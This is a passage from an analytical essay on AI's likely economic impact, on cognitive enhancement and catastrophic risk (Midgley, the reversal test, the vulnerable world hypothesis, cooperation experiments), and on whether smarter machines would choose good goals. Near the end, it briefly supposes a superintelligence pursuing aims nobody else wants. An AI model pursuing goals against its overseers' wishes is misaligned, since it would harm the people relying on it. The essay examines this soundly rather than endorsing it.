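The formula counts only research effort, so MacAskill and Moorhouse also try a version in which effort depends on cognitive labour *C* and physical inputs *P*, such as laboratories and people to run experiments:

S = C^0.7 × P^0.3

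If *P* stays fixed, progress at ten times the old rate requires about 80 times as much cognitive labour at the start, instead of 21.5 times. The paper cautiously raises its estimate of the total increase needed from 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold, and its projections still exceed that by a wide margin.

However, this formula lets thinking make up for missing equipment without limit. A laboratory with one microscope can achieve any amount of research if its staff think hard enough about where to point it. Jones's research model, by contrast, usually treats such inputs as complements, and combines them with a harmonic mean. With the same weights, that gives:

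S = 1 ÷ (0.7/C + 0.3/P)

If *P* stays at its starting value of 1, *S* can never exceed 3.3, no matter how large *C* becomes. Progress would then start at no more than 2.5 times its old rate, and ten years would bring about 18 years' worth of progress at the old rate. Both versions use the same forecast of AI's abilities. With the harmonic mean, progress could reach ten times its old rate only if physical inputs grew at least 6.5-fold at the start and kept growing afterwards.

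MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge a similar difficulty in a footnote. They consider a formula in which each tenfold increase in effort adds the same amount to the rate of progress. Under this formula, a ten-million-fold increase in effort would make progress about 13 times as fast, before accounting for discoveries getting harder. When that is included, they write, "the case no longer seems clear".

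They offer several reasons why physical limits may matter less than this. One is that overall progress is an average across fields, so great advances in mathematics and computer science could make up for slow ones in medicine. But another of their footnotes shows why the average can mislead. American farming became enormously more productive, but because people want only so much food, it shrank to less than 1% of the economy. A field that AI makes extremely productive could shrink in the same way.

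They also argue that researchers with abundant AI could reuse old data, simulate more, and spend the equivalent of millions of years of thought planning the best experiments. This would help, but as in Luuk's simulation, researchers would still have to run the necessary experiments.

Their best reply is that physical inputs won't stay fixed, because AI would design robots and factories that build more robots and factories. Suppose a robot costs $100,000 and does the work of five people who each earn $50,000 a year. After $25,000 in annual running costs, it earns $225,000 a year and pays for itself in less than six months. If owners reinvested the money in more robots, the number of robots could double every few months.

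The calculation requires a robot that can do a skilled person's job, and MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the dexterity of general-purpose robots in 2025 to that of an "extremely drunk person". Each robot would also earn less as the supply grew. Still, if robots become good enough, the assumption of fixed equipment no longer holds, and neither does the low ceiling based on it. The forecast of a century of progress in a decade therefore depends as much on robotics as on intelligence.

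### AI as normal technology

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a "normal technology", like electricity or the internet, and expect it to transform the economy over decades. They also argue that power, the ability to change one's environment, matters more than intelligence. A highly intelligent system has little power if nobody gives it money, equipment or permission to act, and people can decide how much of these to give it.

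Narayanan and Kapoor divide progress into stages that move at different speeds. Researchers invent a new method, companies turn it into products, people and firms start using the products, and organisations then adapt their procedures, structures and rules. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* contrasts this account with *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which a company develops superintelligence in relative isolation. Narayanan and Kapoor think later inventions depend on what people learn from using earlier ones.

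The history of electricity shows why reorganisation takes so long. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained little, because they kept the shafts and belts that carried power to every machine. The large gains came decades later, when owners gave each machine its own motor and rebuilt the factory around the flow of work.

Fukuyama gives the example of clean water in struggling cities in the developing world. Engineers already know what a good municipal water system looks like. The obstacles are residents who don't want to pay more, unions that fear job losses, a finance minister with other priorities and, in some places, armed gangs that resell water. The example comes from a conversation in which he heard an engineer from a leading AI company suggest that artificial general intelligence would soon provide these cities with clean water.

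Fukuyama goes too far when he concludes that a superintelligent machine might understand these problems but would have "no way of overcoming them". A good planner might find a cheaper design, or a deal that compensates the workers. But a plan doesn't make the gangs leave, and cities with excellent advisers have failed to solve such problems for decades.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor add that earlier technology has often already sped up the parts of a job that AI can do. Regulation or other outside constraints often slow the remaining parts. American air traffic control still depends on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the drawbacks are obvious. In law and some other fields, they argue, competition can cancel out the gains. If both sides in a lawsuit use AI to file twice as many documents,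 neither is more likely to win and the court has more to read.

They admit that many readers find their central claim almost tautological. The claim is that AI brings benefits and harms when people use it, not when a laboratory finishes it, and this would be true whether adoption takes three years or thirty. Their prediction that it will take decades is the part that could be wrong. They say that neither disappointing models nor new breakthroughs should change anyone's mind about that prediction, so the evidence has to come from how fast AI spreads.

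### Replies and changes of position

In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, which also produced *AI 2027*, disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims, beginning with slow diffusion. Its main argument is that AI will start improving itself within two to ten years. The group expects the resulting models to be so capable that earlier judgements about what AI can't do will no longer matter.

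Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the most important limits lie outside the AI system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. This is a good answer when the limit is a year-long trial or a legislature that won't vote, but it is weaker when the limit is skill, because the system might gain that skill by improving itself.

MacAskill and Moorhouse give a better reason to doubt that institutions would delay growth. If automated industry could double its output every few years, a single country that waived slow permits would soon have most of the world's industry, and its rivals would be under heavy pressure to follow. This shows that institutions may remove delays when the rewards are large enough. But the argument assumes that factories can already run and multiply with little human labour, so it can't explain how the first such factories would overcome the same delays.

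In his July keynote at a machine-learning conference, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) called the normal-technology framework correct and useful "unless/until there's a discontinuity". He also said he wasn't losing sleep over self-improving AI. According to a footnote in the 2025 guide, the whole thesis might be wrong, and this would be more likely if AI achieved recursive self-improvement.

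Chan and colleagues consider an intelligence explosion possible but accept that even generally superhuman AI may not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time. One of them, Tom Davidson, has written with MacAskill about self-improving AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse did not sign the paper, so it isn't a retraction of their forecast.

The same paper gives evidence that such an explosion could begin. Whether it would depends on *r*, the returns to research effort. Once AI does all AI research, better AI supplies more research effort, while further improvements become harder to find. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1, because the extra effort outweighs the added difficulty, and slows if *r* is below 1. Estimates for three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way, AI progress would become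 ten times as fast within about 18 months.

AI research also needs computing power for experiments, which might limit its progress. An *r* above 1 would make AI better, but *r* doesn't measure how quickly a hospital or a steelworks would change. The Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) treats both slow change over decades and explosive change over months as possible.

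### How fast people are using AI

Companies can give hundreds of millions of people access to a new model overnight, but people with access don't necessarily use it. Narayanan and Kapoor note that ChatGPT gained 100 million users in about two months, then apparently took another year to reach 200 million. Almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users were using them on any given day. In a survey by the American Medical Association, 11% of doctors in 2023 and 12% in 2024 said they asked a chatbot for a second opinion on diagnoses.

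One of these examples also shows how quickly a barrier can disappear. When OpenAI released GPT-5, which automatically determines when to think longer, use of the thinking models rose dramatically. Many users had apparently just not selected the better model before, rather than rejected it.

The fastest adoption has been inside the AI companies. According to Anthropic figures cited by Chan and colleagues, AI wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. The share of the company's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

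Anthropic produced these figures itself, and they cover different tasks and years from the medical survey, so the comparison is rough. But the contrast fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account of what slows diffusion. A programmer can test code within minutes and needs no regulator's approval, while a doctor has to consider malpractice liability, professional codes and rules on medical devices. The figures also fit the AI Futures Project's view in one respect, because people have adopted AI fastest in AI research, the work that matters most for self-improvement.

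Greater adoption doesn't guarantee an equal rise in output, either. In the study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, software releases rose by only 30%, much less than coding activity did. If the whole software industry achieved that gain, the extra software was as valuable as the rest, and the industry made up 5% of the economy, total output would rise by 1.5%. Spread over five years, that is about 0.3 percentage points of extra growth a year, which would be welcome but would not transform the economy.

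### Growth under a stated condition

Many surveys ask experts only when a certain kind of AI will arrive. Karnofsky thought the most useful one available in 2016 was a survey of leading researchers. They gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of AI that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median year for a 10% chance was 2024. He worried that most answers were off the cuff and that few people had broken the question into parts. The dates also don't show how much the economy would grow once such AI existed.

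A forecast of growth alone has the opposite problem, because it hides what the forecaster thinks about AI. Suppose two economists both predict average growth of 3.6% a year in the 2040s. Their reasons could be completely different:

| | Chance of AI that can do most jobs | Growth with it | Growth without it | Average forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economist A | 20% | 10% | 2% | 3.6% |
| Economist B | 80% | 4% | 2% | 3.6% |

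A conditional forecast, which estimates economic growth given a stated level of AI capability, can show where economists disagree about AI's effects. For example, economist A doubts that AI will reach that level but thinks it would transform the economy, while economist B expects AI to reach it but to change much less. If such AI appeared tomorrow, A would raise the growth forecast to 10% and B only to 4%.

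A forecast of economic growth conditional on advanced AI has to specify what the AI can do. Asking how fast the economy would grow given *transformative* AI is almost circular, since by Karnofsky's original definition AI is transformative only if it causes an enormous change. His definition is useful only for naming the outcome. "Superintelligence" is also a risky condition, because some people take it to include the power to overcome any obstacle. A better condition would list tasks, costs and error rates. It would leave out how many firms use the AI, since that is part of what the forecaster has to predict.

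### Multiplying the factors

The same approach works for a single technology. A forecaster estimates the chance that an AI capability will arrive, the chance that the technology will work given that capability, and the chance that people will use it given that it works. Multiplying the three gives the chance that the capability will arrive and people will use the technology. The forecaster then does the same for the case in which the capability doesn't arrive, and adds the two results.

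Suppose superintelligence has a 70% chance of arriving by 2040, and we want to estimate the chance that a cheap new membrane for turning seawater into drinking water will be in wide use by 2050. All the numbers here are invented for illustration. If superintelligence arrives by 2040, the membrane has a 60% chance of working in time and, if it works, a 40% chance of wide use. That gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4, or about 17%. If it doesn't, researchers have a 35% chance of making the membrane work in time, and the chance of wide use is again 40%. That adds 0.3 × 0.35 × 0.4, or about 4%, for a total of 21%.

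Somebody who says "superintelligence is 70% likely, so we'll probably solve the water shortage" presents the first factor as the whole forecast. The engineer in Fukuyama's story did much the same. This is an easy mistake because the first factor gets most of the attention. Benchmarks and trend lines track it, and famous people argue about dates, but nobody publishes regular data on how willing water authorities are to dig up streets.

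The table applies the method to two more cases, with the same 70% chance of superintelligence.

| Technology | Works if superintelligence arrives | Works if it doesn't | Widely used if it works | Overall chance of wide use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary water system in a struggling city | 100% | 100% | 30% | 30% |
| New seawater membrane | 60% | 35% | 40% | 21% |
| Molecular factory | 10% | 1% | 50% | 4% |

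If superintelligence became certain, the chance of wide use would rise only from 21% to 24% for the membrane and from 4% to 5% for the molecular factory, and would stay at 30% for the water system. Doubling the chance that people use a working membrane would raise its chance of wide use to 42%. With these numbers, even complete agreement about when superintelligence will arrive could hardly change the forecast.

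An optimist can object that superintelligence would also help get technology used, for example by negotiating with the unions. The method can include this effect. If superintelligence raised the chance of use for the water system from 30% to 50%, the overall chance would be 44% (0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.3). The optimist would then have to defend the 50% estimate, which is harder than asserting that a sufficiently intelligent machine would succeed.

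Each factor must also be conditional on the ones before it. Suppose there are two equally likely political futures. In the open one, the membrane has an 80% chance of working and, if it works, a 70% chance of wide use. In the obstructive one, the chances are 40% and 10%. The overall chance that the membrane works and is widely used is 30% (half of 0.8 × 0.7 plus half of 0.4 × 0.1). Multiplying the average chances, 60% and 40%, gives 24%, which is too low because a world in which the membrane works is more likely to be the open one. The chance of wide use, given that the membrane works, is 50%.

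Dependence can also lower the result. If superintelligence arrives after a frightening accident, governments may restrict whatever it designs. If it arrives in 2039, there may be time to invent the membrane by 2050 but not to build the plants.

Sceptics can misuse the method by adding steps until almost any outcome looks unlikely. Ten steps with an 80% chance each give a combined chance of only 11%. That figure is misleading if success at one step makes the next more likely, or if there are other routes to the same result.

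Technologies that we already have a way to develop without superintelligence deserve the most attention here, because forecasts about them depend least on the disputed first factor. Specialised systems have already changed weather forecasting and protein structure prediction. Karnofsky's narrow research systems and Drexler's services would extend this pattern.

Even if AI became no more capable, it could spread much more widely as it gets cheaper. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task will fall at least fourfold a year if current trends in hardware and efficiency continue. At that rate, a task that costs a billion dollars now would cost about $244,000 after six years and less than $1,000 after ten. They caution that the savings would be smaller if much useful work still required the newest and largest models, as it might in cyber defence, where attackers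 would get cheaper AI too.

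## Making people smarter: would the world be better or more dangerous?

A technology can work, spread to almost every country and still do enormous harm. Thomas Midgley, an American engineer who worked for General Motors in the 1920s, invented two such technologies. Both solved a hard technical problem and came into very wide use, so they passed the first two steps, discovery and use.

### Midgley's two inventions

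Midgley's first problem was engine knock, which happens when part of the fuel in a cylinder explodes at the wrong moment, wasting power and damaging the engine. In December 1921, after years of testing additives, he found that a tiny amount of tetraethyl lead prevented knock. Leaded petrol went on sale in February 1923 and later spread around the world.

Physicians had known for centuries that lead is poisonous, and Midgley took time off in early 1923 to recover from lead poisoning. In October 1924 five workers died after exposure to tetraethyl lead at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey. Midgley responded by washing his hands in the liquid in front of reporters and breathing its vapour for about a minute. The next year Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, warned that exhaust fumes would slowly poison people in city streets. The US Surgeon General appointed a committee, which found no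 good grounds for a ban and asked for more research. For decades the industry paid for most of that research. Midgley also knew that ethanol reduced engine knock, but engines needed far more of it than of tetraethyl lead, and General Motors could not control the supply because any distiller could make it.

McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022), in *Half of US Population Exposed to Adverse Lead Levels in Early Childhood*, combined blood tests, records of petrol use and earlier research on lead and IQ. They estimated that lead had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of about 824 million points, or 2.6 points each on average, and by about 6 points each for people born in the late 1960s. These figures come from a model, since nobody knows what each person would have scored without lead exposure.

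Midgley's second problem was that refrigerators contained toxic or flammable gases, such as ammonia and methyl chloride, and leaks sometimes killed people in their homes. In 1928 he and his colleagues found a replacement among the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which are compounds of chlorine, fluorine and carbon. It didn't burn and was barely toxic, which he demonstrated in 1930 by inhaling some and blowing out a candle. CFCs made refrigeration much safer, and manufacturers later put them in air conditioners and spray cans.

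In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs last long enough to drift into the upper atmosphere, where sunlight breaks them up and releases chlorine. The chlorine destroys the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet radiation. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985.

Scientists also did much to limit the damage. Clair Patterson, a geochemist who had needed uncontaminated samples to measure the age of the Earth, showed in the 1960s how much lead people had added to the environment. In 1979 Herbert Needleman, a paediatrician and child psychiatrist, linked lead in children's teeth to lower test scores. The United States began removing lead from petrol in the 1970s and banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell it, stopped in 2021.

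Governments agreed to limit CFCs in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 and later agreed to phase them out. A UN-backed scientific panel expects the ozone layer to return to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world and 2066 over Antarctica. The repair is only partial, because people who lost IQ points to lead exposure as children did not get them back.

Both times, Midgley solved the problem his employer had given him. Customers immediately got a smoother engine or a safer refrigerator. The harm was largely to other people and appeared years or decades later, so sales figures did not reflect it.

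Greater intelligence would have had different effects on leaded petrol and CFCs. The companies that sold leaded petrol already had good reason to suspect the danger, but little incentive to act. A cleverer Midgley might just have found the additive sooner. When CFCs were invented in 1928, much of the evidence against them didn't exist yet. Sydney Chapman didn't explain how sunlight forms ozone until 1930, and James Lovelock first detected CFCs in the open air in the early 1970s. A better chemist might have asked in 1928 where a gas that reacts with almost nothing would end up, but answering the question required measurements.

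### The reversal test

Cognitive enhancement means raising people's mental abilities, in this debate usually through drugs, implants or genetic changes. Its supporters can reply that Patterson, Molina and Rowland also used their intelligence, and that a smarter population would have more people like them. Jefferson, Douglas and colleagues (2014), in *Enhancement and Civic Virtue*, argue that enhancement could also benefit people who never receive it, by making their fellow citizens better at running a political community.

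Opponents worry that smarter people would be better at designing weapons or would oppress everyone else. Some also think the benefits would cancel out if everybody became smarter, as they do when everyone at a concert stands up to see better. The benefits do cancel out in competition for places at a famous university, but a cure for malaria is just as useful to a patient however smart other people are.

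Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, proposed a way to check whether opposition to raising human intelligence comes from status quo bias, an irrational preference for things as they are. Anyone who thinks raising intelligence would have bad overall consequences should ask whether lowering it would be better. Most opponents would think lowering it is bad too. They must then believe that people happen to have about the best possible level of intelligence, with a small change in either direction making things worse.

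It would be a surprising coincidence if the present level of human intelligence were a local optimum, since intelligence can take many values and only a few of them could be local optima. Bostrom and Ord therefore place the burden of proof on anyone who opposes both raising and lowering it. If that person can't explain why the present level is best, we have reason to suspect bias.

One way to meet the burden is to argue that evolution has already found the best level of intelligence. Bostrom and Ord accept this kind of argument for the size of the heart relative to the body, but not for intelligence. Larger brains use more energy, which mattered when food was scarce but matters little now. Evolution also favours traits that help people leave descendants, whether or not those traits make life go well.

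Another answer is that making the change would be too costly. If everyone became four inches taller, we would have to redesign buildings and vehicles for no obvious benefit, so we could reasonably reject becoming either taller or shorter. Smarter children might need new school curricula, but schools often rewrite those anyway, and the benefits of enhancement would last.

Bostrom and Ord add a "double reversal test" to deal with transition costs and similar objections together. Imagine that a poison enters the water supply and causes mild brain damage, and that a safe gene therapy raises everyone's intelligence just enough to compensate. Most people would want the therapy. Years later the poison starts to disappear, which will leave people smarter than they were originally. It would be absurd to add more poison to prevent this. But if the result is good, Bostrom and Ord argue, it would also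 have been good to use the therapy without any poison.

Something like the second half of this story happened when countries removed lead from petrol. Their children grew up with higher IQs than they would otherwise have had, and nobody proposed putting the lead back to keep the world safe. This supports the view that a gain of a few points is good, but it isn't a pure test of attitudes to intelligence, because lead also damages the heart and kidneys, and removing it only returned IQs to normal. Bostrom and Ord note that the reversal test gives a less definite answer for very large changes.

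The test also works poorly against people who object to the timing of enhancement. Raising intelligence might create new dangers before people were ready for them. Lowering everyone's intelligence would leave less capable people to manage existing dangers, such as nuclear weapons. Someone could therefore oppose both changes without believing that present intelligence is ideal.

### More people able to cause a catastrophe

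In 2008 the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu made an argument of this kind. Savulescu was no general opponent of enhancement, and had argued that parents should select the best children they can. Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, reproduces the five claims in which they summarised their case:

1. Causing great harm is much easier than doing an equal amount of good.
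2. Scientific progress, which cognitive enhancement would speed up, makes it increasingly possible for small groups or even individuals to harm millions of people, for example with biological weapons.
3. Even if only a tiny fraction of people want to do this, a population as large as the world's will include some of them, unless humanity becomes much more moral.
4. Moral improvement on that scale isn't possible now and probably won't be soon.
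5. Scientific progress is therefore "in one respect for the worse", and faster progress through cognitive enhancement adds to the problem until people have effective ways to improve morality.

A simple calculation shows why the second and third claims matter so much together. Suppose 1,000 people are able to cause a disaster, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of doing so in any year. If their decisions are independent, the yearly chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1%. If knowledge spreads until 100,000 people have the same ability, that chance rises to about 63%, even though each person's chance of causing a disaster is still 1 in 100,000.

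| People able to cause a disaster | Yearly chance that each one does | Chance of a disaster within a year | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 10% |
| 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 63% | More than 99.9% |
| 100,000 | 1 in 200,000 | 39% | 99% |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1% | 10% |

The third row shows that halving everyone's chance of causing a disaster would not be nearly enough to bring the risk back to where it started. Each person would have to become a hundred times less likely to cause one. A defence that stopped 99% of attempts would have the same effect without changing anybody's character.

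These numbers are invented, and the calculation leaves out what the other capable people do. Almost none of the 99,000 newcomers would ever cause a disaster, and some would work on vaccines or catch attackers. Whether enhancement makes the world more dangerous depends on whether these people can protect others as easily as a few can attack them, which is the subject of the first claim.

### Is it easier to harm than to help?

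Harris finds the first claim "totally implausible". Persson and Savulescu cite a gunman who killed 32 people within minutes, and write that it is almost never possible to save as many in that time. Harris replies that someone who raises the alarm during a school fire can do so. In December 2009 Jasper Schuringa, a passenger on a flight to Detroit, tackled a man who was trying to set off a bomb, and probably saved all 290 people on board.

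Persson and Savulescu (2011), in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, argue that opportunities to save several lives are rare. Most drivers could kill several people on any day by steering into a crowd, but they can save several people only when those people are already in danger and the driver is able to stop it. Persson and Savulescu concede that most people in rich countries could save about 1,350 lives over a lifetime by giving to effective charities. They discount this example because it depends on extreme inequality and on the people who built the charities. But a driver who kills also depends on the people who built the car.

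In a second argument, they compare a life to a house of cards, which needs many cards to stay up but falls if one is removed. A killer therefore takes away a person's entire future, while a rescuer provides only one of the many things that person needs to go on living and so can't claim credit for that whole future.

This is hard to reconcile with their own definition of benefiting people, which is making them better off than they would have been without the action. If a swimmer would have drowned but lives another 40 good years after a rescue, the rescuer has given the swimmer 40 good years, as many as a murderer would take by killing someone with 40 good years left.

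Their argument is strongest for irreversible harms. They use the term "Ultimate Harm" for an act that makes worthwhile life on Earth impossible forever, and point out that no act could do the opposite and guarantee that such life continues. Stopping an attacker today does not guarantee this, because another may succeed tomorrow.

They also compare attack and defence. The World Health Organization needed ten years and a programme covering every country to eradicate smallpox, but someone who released the virus in major airports could start an epidemic much faster. A defence against one disease also leaves people exposed to others. Their example was Ebola, for which the best vaccine they knew of had to be given to monkeys within 30 minutes of exposure. That example is now out of date, because a 2015 trial in Guinea found another vaccine highly protective and regulators approved it in 2019. Science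 did produce the defence, as Harris would expect, but an attacker could still choose a different virus.

### Would delay be safer?

Fenton argued in *The perils of failing to enhance* (2010) that postponing cognitive enhancement until people have improved morally, in case progress is dangerous, could defeat its own purpose. Researchers don't yet know how to make people much more moral, and the scientific progress that would come from cognitive enhancement might be what allows them to find out. Gordon and Ragonese similarly argue in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* that a delay would threaten the development of moral enhancement as well as life-saving research.

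Harris goes further and argues that moral enhancement must largely consist of cognitive enhancement. A racist, for example, usually holds false beliefs about other groups and generalises recklessly from a few cases, and education can correct both. In *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* (2014), Adam Carter and Emma Gordon also doubt that the two kinds of enhancement are separate aims. But better reasoning doesn't correct every fault. Harris himself distinguishes knowing what is good from doing it, and a person who understands that a plan will kill thousands may still carry it out.

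He also thinks the same insight applies to accidents, since incompetent people with dangerous technology are a threat as well as wicked ones. This is a good reason to expect enhancement to reduce risk somewhat. If half of the disasters in the earlier example were accidents and smarter people avoided all of them, the yearly risk with 100,000 people would fall from 63% to 39%.

Persson and Savulescu accept much of this. They deny that they want to put cognitive enhancement on hold, and ask why people can't pursue cognitive and moral enhancement at once. They had claimed only that scientific progress makes things worse in one respect, not overall. In later work they suggested that technological development became harmful on balance around the middle of the twentieth century, when it produced the means of Ultimate Harm. They thought it would remain so as long as people can't handle those means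 responsibly, but that the solution would still require more science.

Their own remedy has practical problems. In 2008 they wrote that safe and effective moral enhancements should be compulsory if anyone developed them. The treatment would have to reach nearly everyone who might cause a catastrophe, and those people would have the strongest reasons to avoid it. Somebody would also have to decide what counts as a moral improvement and force others to accept it, a power that would be dangerous if misused.

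One historical reply comes from the Oxford Martin School's *Too Smart for Our Own Good*, which notes that Americans gained about 22 IQ points between 1932 and 2002, and that the average number of international conflicts fell from six a year in the 1950s to less than one in the new millennium. This is evidence against the idea that smarter populations are bound to be more violent. But many other things changed over the same period, and deaths in war have risen again in the 2020s. Going 70 years without a catastrophe is also weak evidence that the risk is low. Even with a 1% chance of one every year, there would be about a 50% chance of avoiding any for that long.

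### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom later extended the worry beyond enhancement. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey ones do both good and harm, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People have not drawn a black ball so far, but he sees no sign that this is due to special care.

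Bostrom hypothesises that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point reach a set of capabilities that makes the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless they change how the world is governed. He calls the present situation the "semi-anarchic default condition": governments can't reliably stop individuals from committing serious crimes or solve global problems together, and people have almost every kind of motive.

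He illustrates it by imagining that nuclear weapons were easy to make from ordinary materials, which physicists before the 1930s could not have ruled out. If they had been, some of the millions of people able to build a bomb would have used one, much as in Persson and Savulescu's argument. But the hypothesis also covers dangers that don't require malice, such as a technology that makes it safest for a country to attack first, or one that lets millions of people each do a little damage that adds up to a catastrophe.

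CFCs show how much can depend on luck. Atom for atom, bromine destroys far more ozone than chlorine. Paul Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Molina and Rowland, observed that if industry had developed similar compounds with bromine instead, the world might have faced a catastrophic ozone hole in every season during the 1970s, before anyone knew how to respond. Midgley's group had no ozone-related reason to prefer chlorine.

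Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, and smarter people would draw them faster. They might also be better at recognising a dangerous ball before drawing it and at preparing a defence. The comparison makes invention look more random than it is, because researchers choose what to work on. Bostrom himself recommends developing protective technologies before dangerous ones. The effect of greater intelligence therefore depends on what people use it for first.

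The hypothesis is hard to test because it could be true even if no such technology appears in our lifetimes. Bostrom's possible remedies also carry risks. Preventing every individual from using an easily made weapon could require constant surveillance of everybody, and a government capable of that could itself cause a catastrophe. He says safety might require these measures in a vulnerable world, but he doesn't claim that we should adopt them now.

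### Do smarter people cooperate better?

Better cooperation would help with many of these dangers, and experimental evidence suggests that intelligence promotes it. In *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019) studied groups of people who differed in intelligence but were otherwise similar. They tested 792 people in all, mostly students at the University of Warwick.

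Participants took an intelligence test made up of visual puzzles. Two days later they returned to play games for money in a group of either higher or lower scorers on the test. The researchers didn't tell them how the groups had been chosen, and almost nobody guessed.

The main game was a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players chose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperated, each earned 48 points, and if both defected, each earned 25. If only one defected, that player earned 50 and the other got 12. After each round there was a 75% chance of another round with the same partner. Once the game ended, everyone started again with a new anonymous partner, and play continued this way for about 45 minutes.

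Defecting against a cooperative partner gains a player 2 points immediately. However, the partner will probably retaliate, and the player earns 23 points less in each later round where both defect than if both had cooperated. At any point, three more rounds remain on average, so the player could lose 69 points by defecting to gain 2.

Both groups began by cooperating at similar rates. Over the session, cooperation rose to between 80 and 90% in the higher-scoring group but stayed at about 40% in the other. Proto and colleagues traced much of the difference to a small error that built up over time. After a round in which both players had cooperated, lower-scoring players were more likely to defect for the immediate gain, which set off retaliation. Higher-scoring players were also, if anything, more consistent in punishing defectors.

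Other versions of the experiment suggest that the smarter players didn't cooperate simply because they were nicer. When the chance of another round was only 50%, cooperation was low in both groups, apart from one unusual session. Cooperating is riskier in this shorter game. A player who starts by cooperating and retaliates against defection does better than one who always defects only if at least 38% of partners use the same strategy, compared with 16% in the longer game. In another game, where nobody could gain by breaking a successful agreement, the two groups did about equally well. Proto and colleagues conclude that intelligence changes how people respond to incentives, rather than directly making them cooperative.

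The results from mixed groups are encouraging evidence for enhancement. Players of all abilities cooperated more over time, and their earnings converged, so the smarter ones did not seem to be exploiting the others. A player of any given ability earned about 3 points fewer a round in a lower-scoring group than in a mixed one. If the result applies outside the laboratory, people would benefit from having smarter neighbours.

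But in those sessions nobody knew how intelligent anyone else was. Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues (2024), in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, found that telling players this reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because smarter players trusted partners of lower ability less. In some games where the players wanted to coordinate but preferred different outcomes, the smarter ones tried to force their own preference. Cooperation might suffer in similar ways if only some people received enhancements and everyone knew who they were. The experiments compared students within one university, so they provide little direct evidence about minds far beyond the normal range.

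### Harm to people outside the game

In these games, everyone who could be harmed by a choice could also respond to it. People harmed by a new technology often can't. General Motors and Standard Oil cooperated very successfully on leaded petrol, and in 1924 they set up a joint company to sell it. Children who breathed the exhaust fumes 40 years later could not retaliate against either company.

We can add such a child to the prisoner's dilemma as an outsider who loses 60 points whenever both players cooperate. The players' incentives are unchanged, since together they still earn 96 points by cooperating and 50 by defecting. But their gain of 46 points is smaller than the outsider's loss. If smarter players raise the rate of mutual cooperation from 40% to 80%, together they earn about 18 more points a round, while the outsider's average loss rises from 24 points to 48. Companies that secretly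 fix prices cooperate in this way at their customers' expense.

The repeated game is also a poor model of someone who wants to release a deadly virus. An attacker who doesn't expect to survive, or doesn't care what happens next, won't be deterred by the prospect of losing other people's cooperation later. Even ordinary players cooperated much less when another round was unlikely, however intelligent they were.

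Outsiders can sometimes gain a way to respond. The Montreal Protocol brought governments into repeated negotiations and restricted trade in CFCs with countries that didn't join, which gave them a reason to join. Every country eventually ratified it. The chemical industry had also begun to develop substitutes, which made agreement easier. Smarter negotiators could probably reach more agreements like this one, leaving aside whether intelligence would give them better final goals. They would still have to choose to represent people who can't bargain for themselves, including future generations.

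## Would a smarter machine choose better goals?

A superintelligence could discover and deploy new technology while pursuing something nobody else wants. If intelligence led to good aims by itself, I. J. Good wouldn't have needed to make docility a condition.

The dispute is about final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake. Intelligence clearly improves instrumental goals, which are means to something else. A man who wants to be healthy will stop drinking his daily tonic if he learns that it contains lead, but his final goal, health, stays the same. It is much less clear that better reasoning would correct final goals.

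### Yudkowsky's early answer

Yudkowsky now warns that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, but in the late 1990s he wanted people to build it as soon as possible. At 17, in *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law* (1996), he announced an essay that offered an "Interim Meaning Of Life", which was to reach the Singularity, the arrival of minds smarter than ours, as fast as possible. The meaning was interim because he expected those minds to find the real one. In *Re: Subjective Morality* (1999), a message to an online mailing list, he wrote "I ain't got a clue" about objective morality and said this was why he was building superintelligences.

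He therefore opposed giving an AI any goal that its designers happened to like. His "Prime Directive", which he defended in *Re: AI Prime Directive* (1998), was "Never allow arbitrary, illogical, or untruthful goals to enter the AI." The writer Damien Broderick asked how a limited human could know in advance what another intelligence would consider arbitrary. Someone else suggested an AI that pursued its own rational self-interest, and Yudkowsky replied that this was a moral prejudice too. He called a goal a "coercion" if the AI couldn't arrive at it by pure logic.

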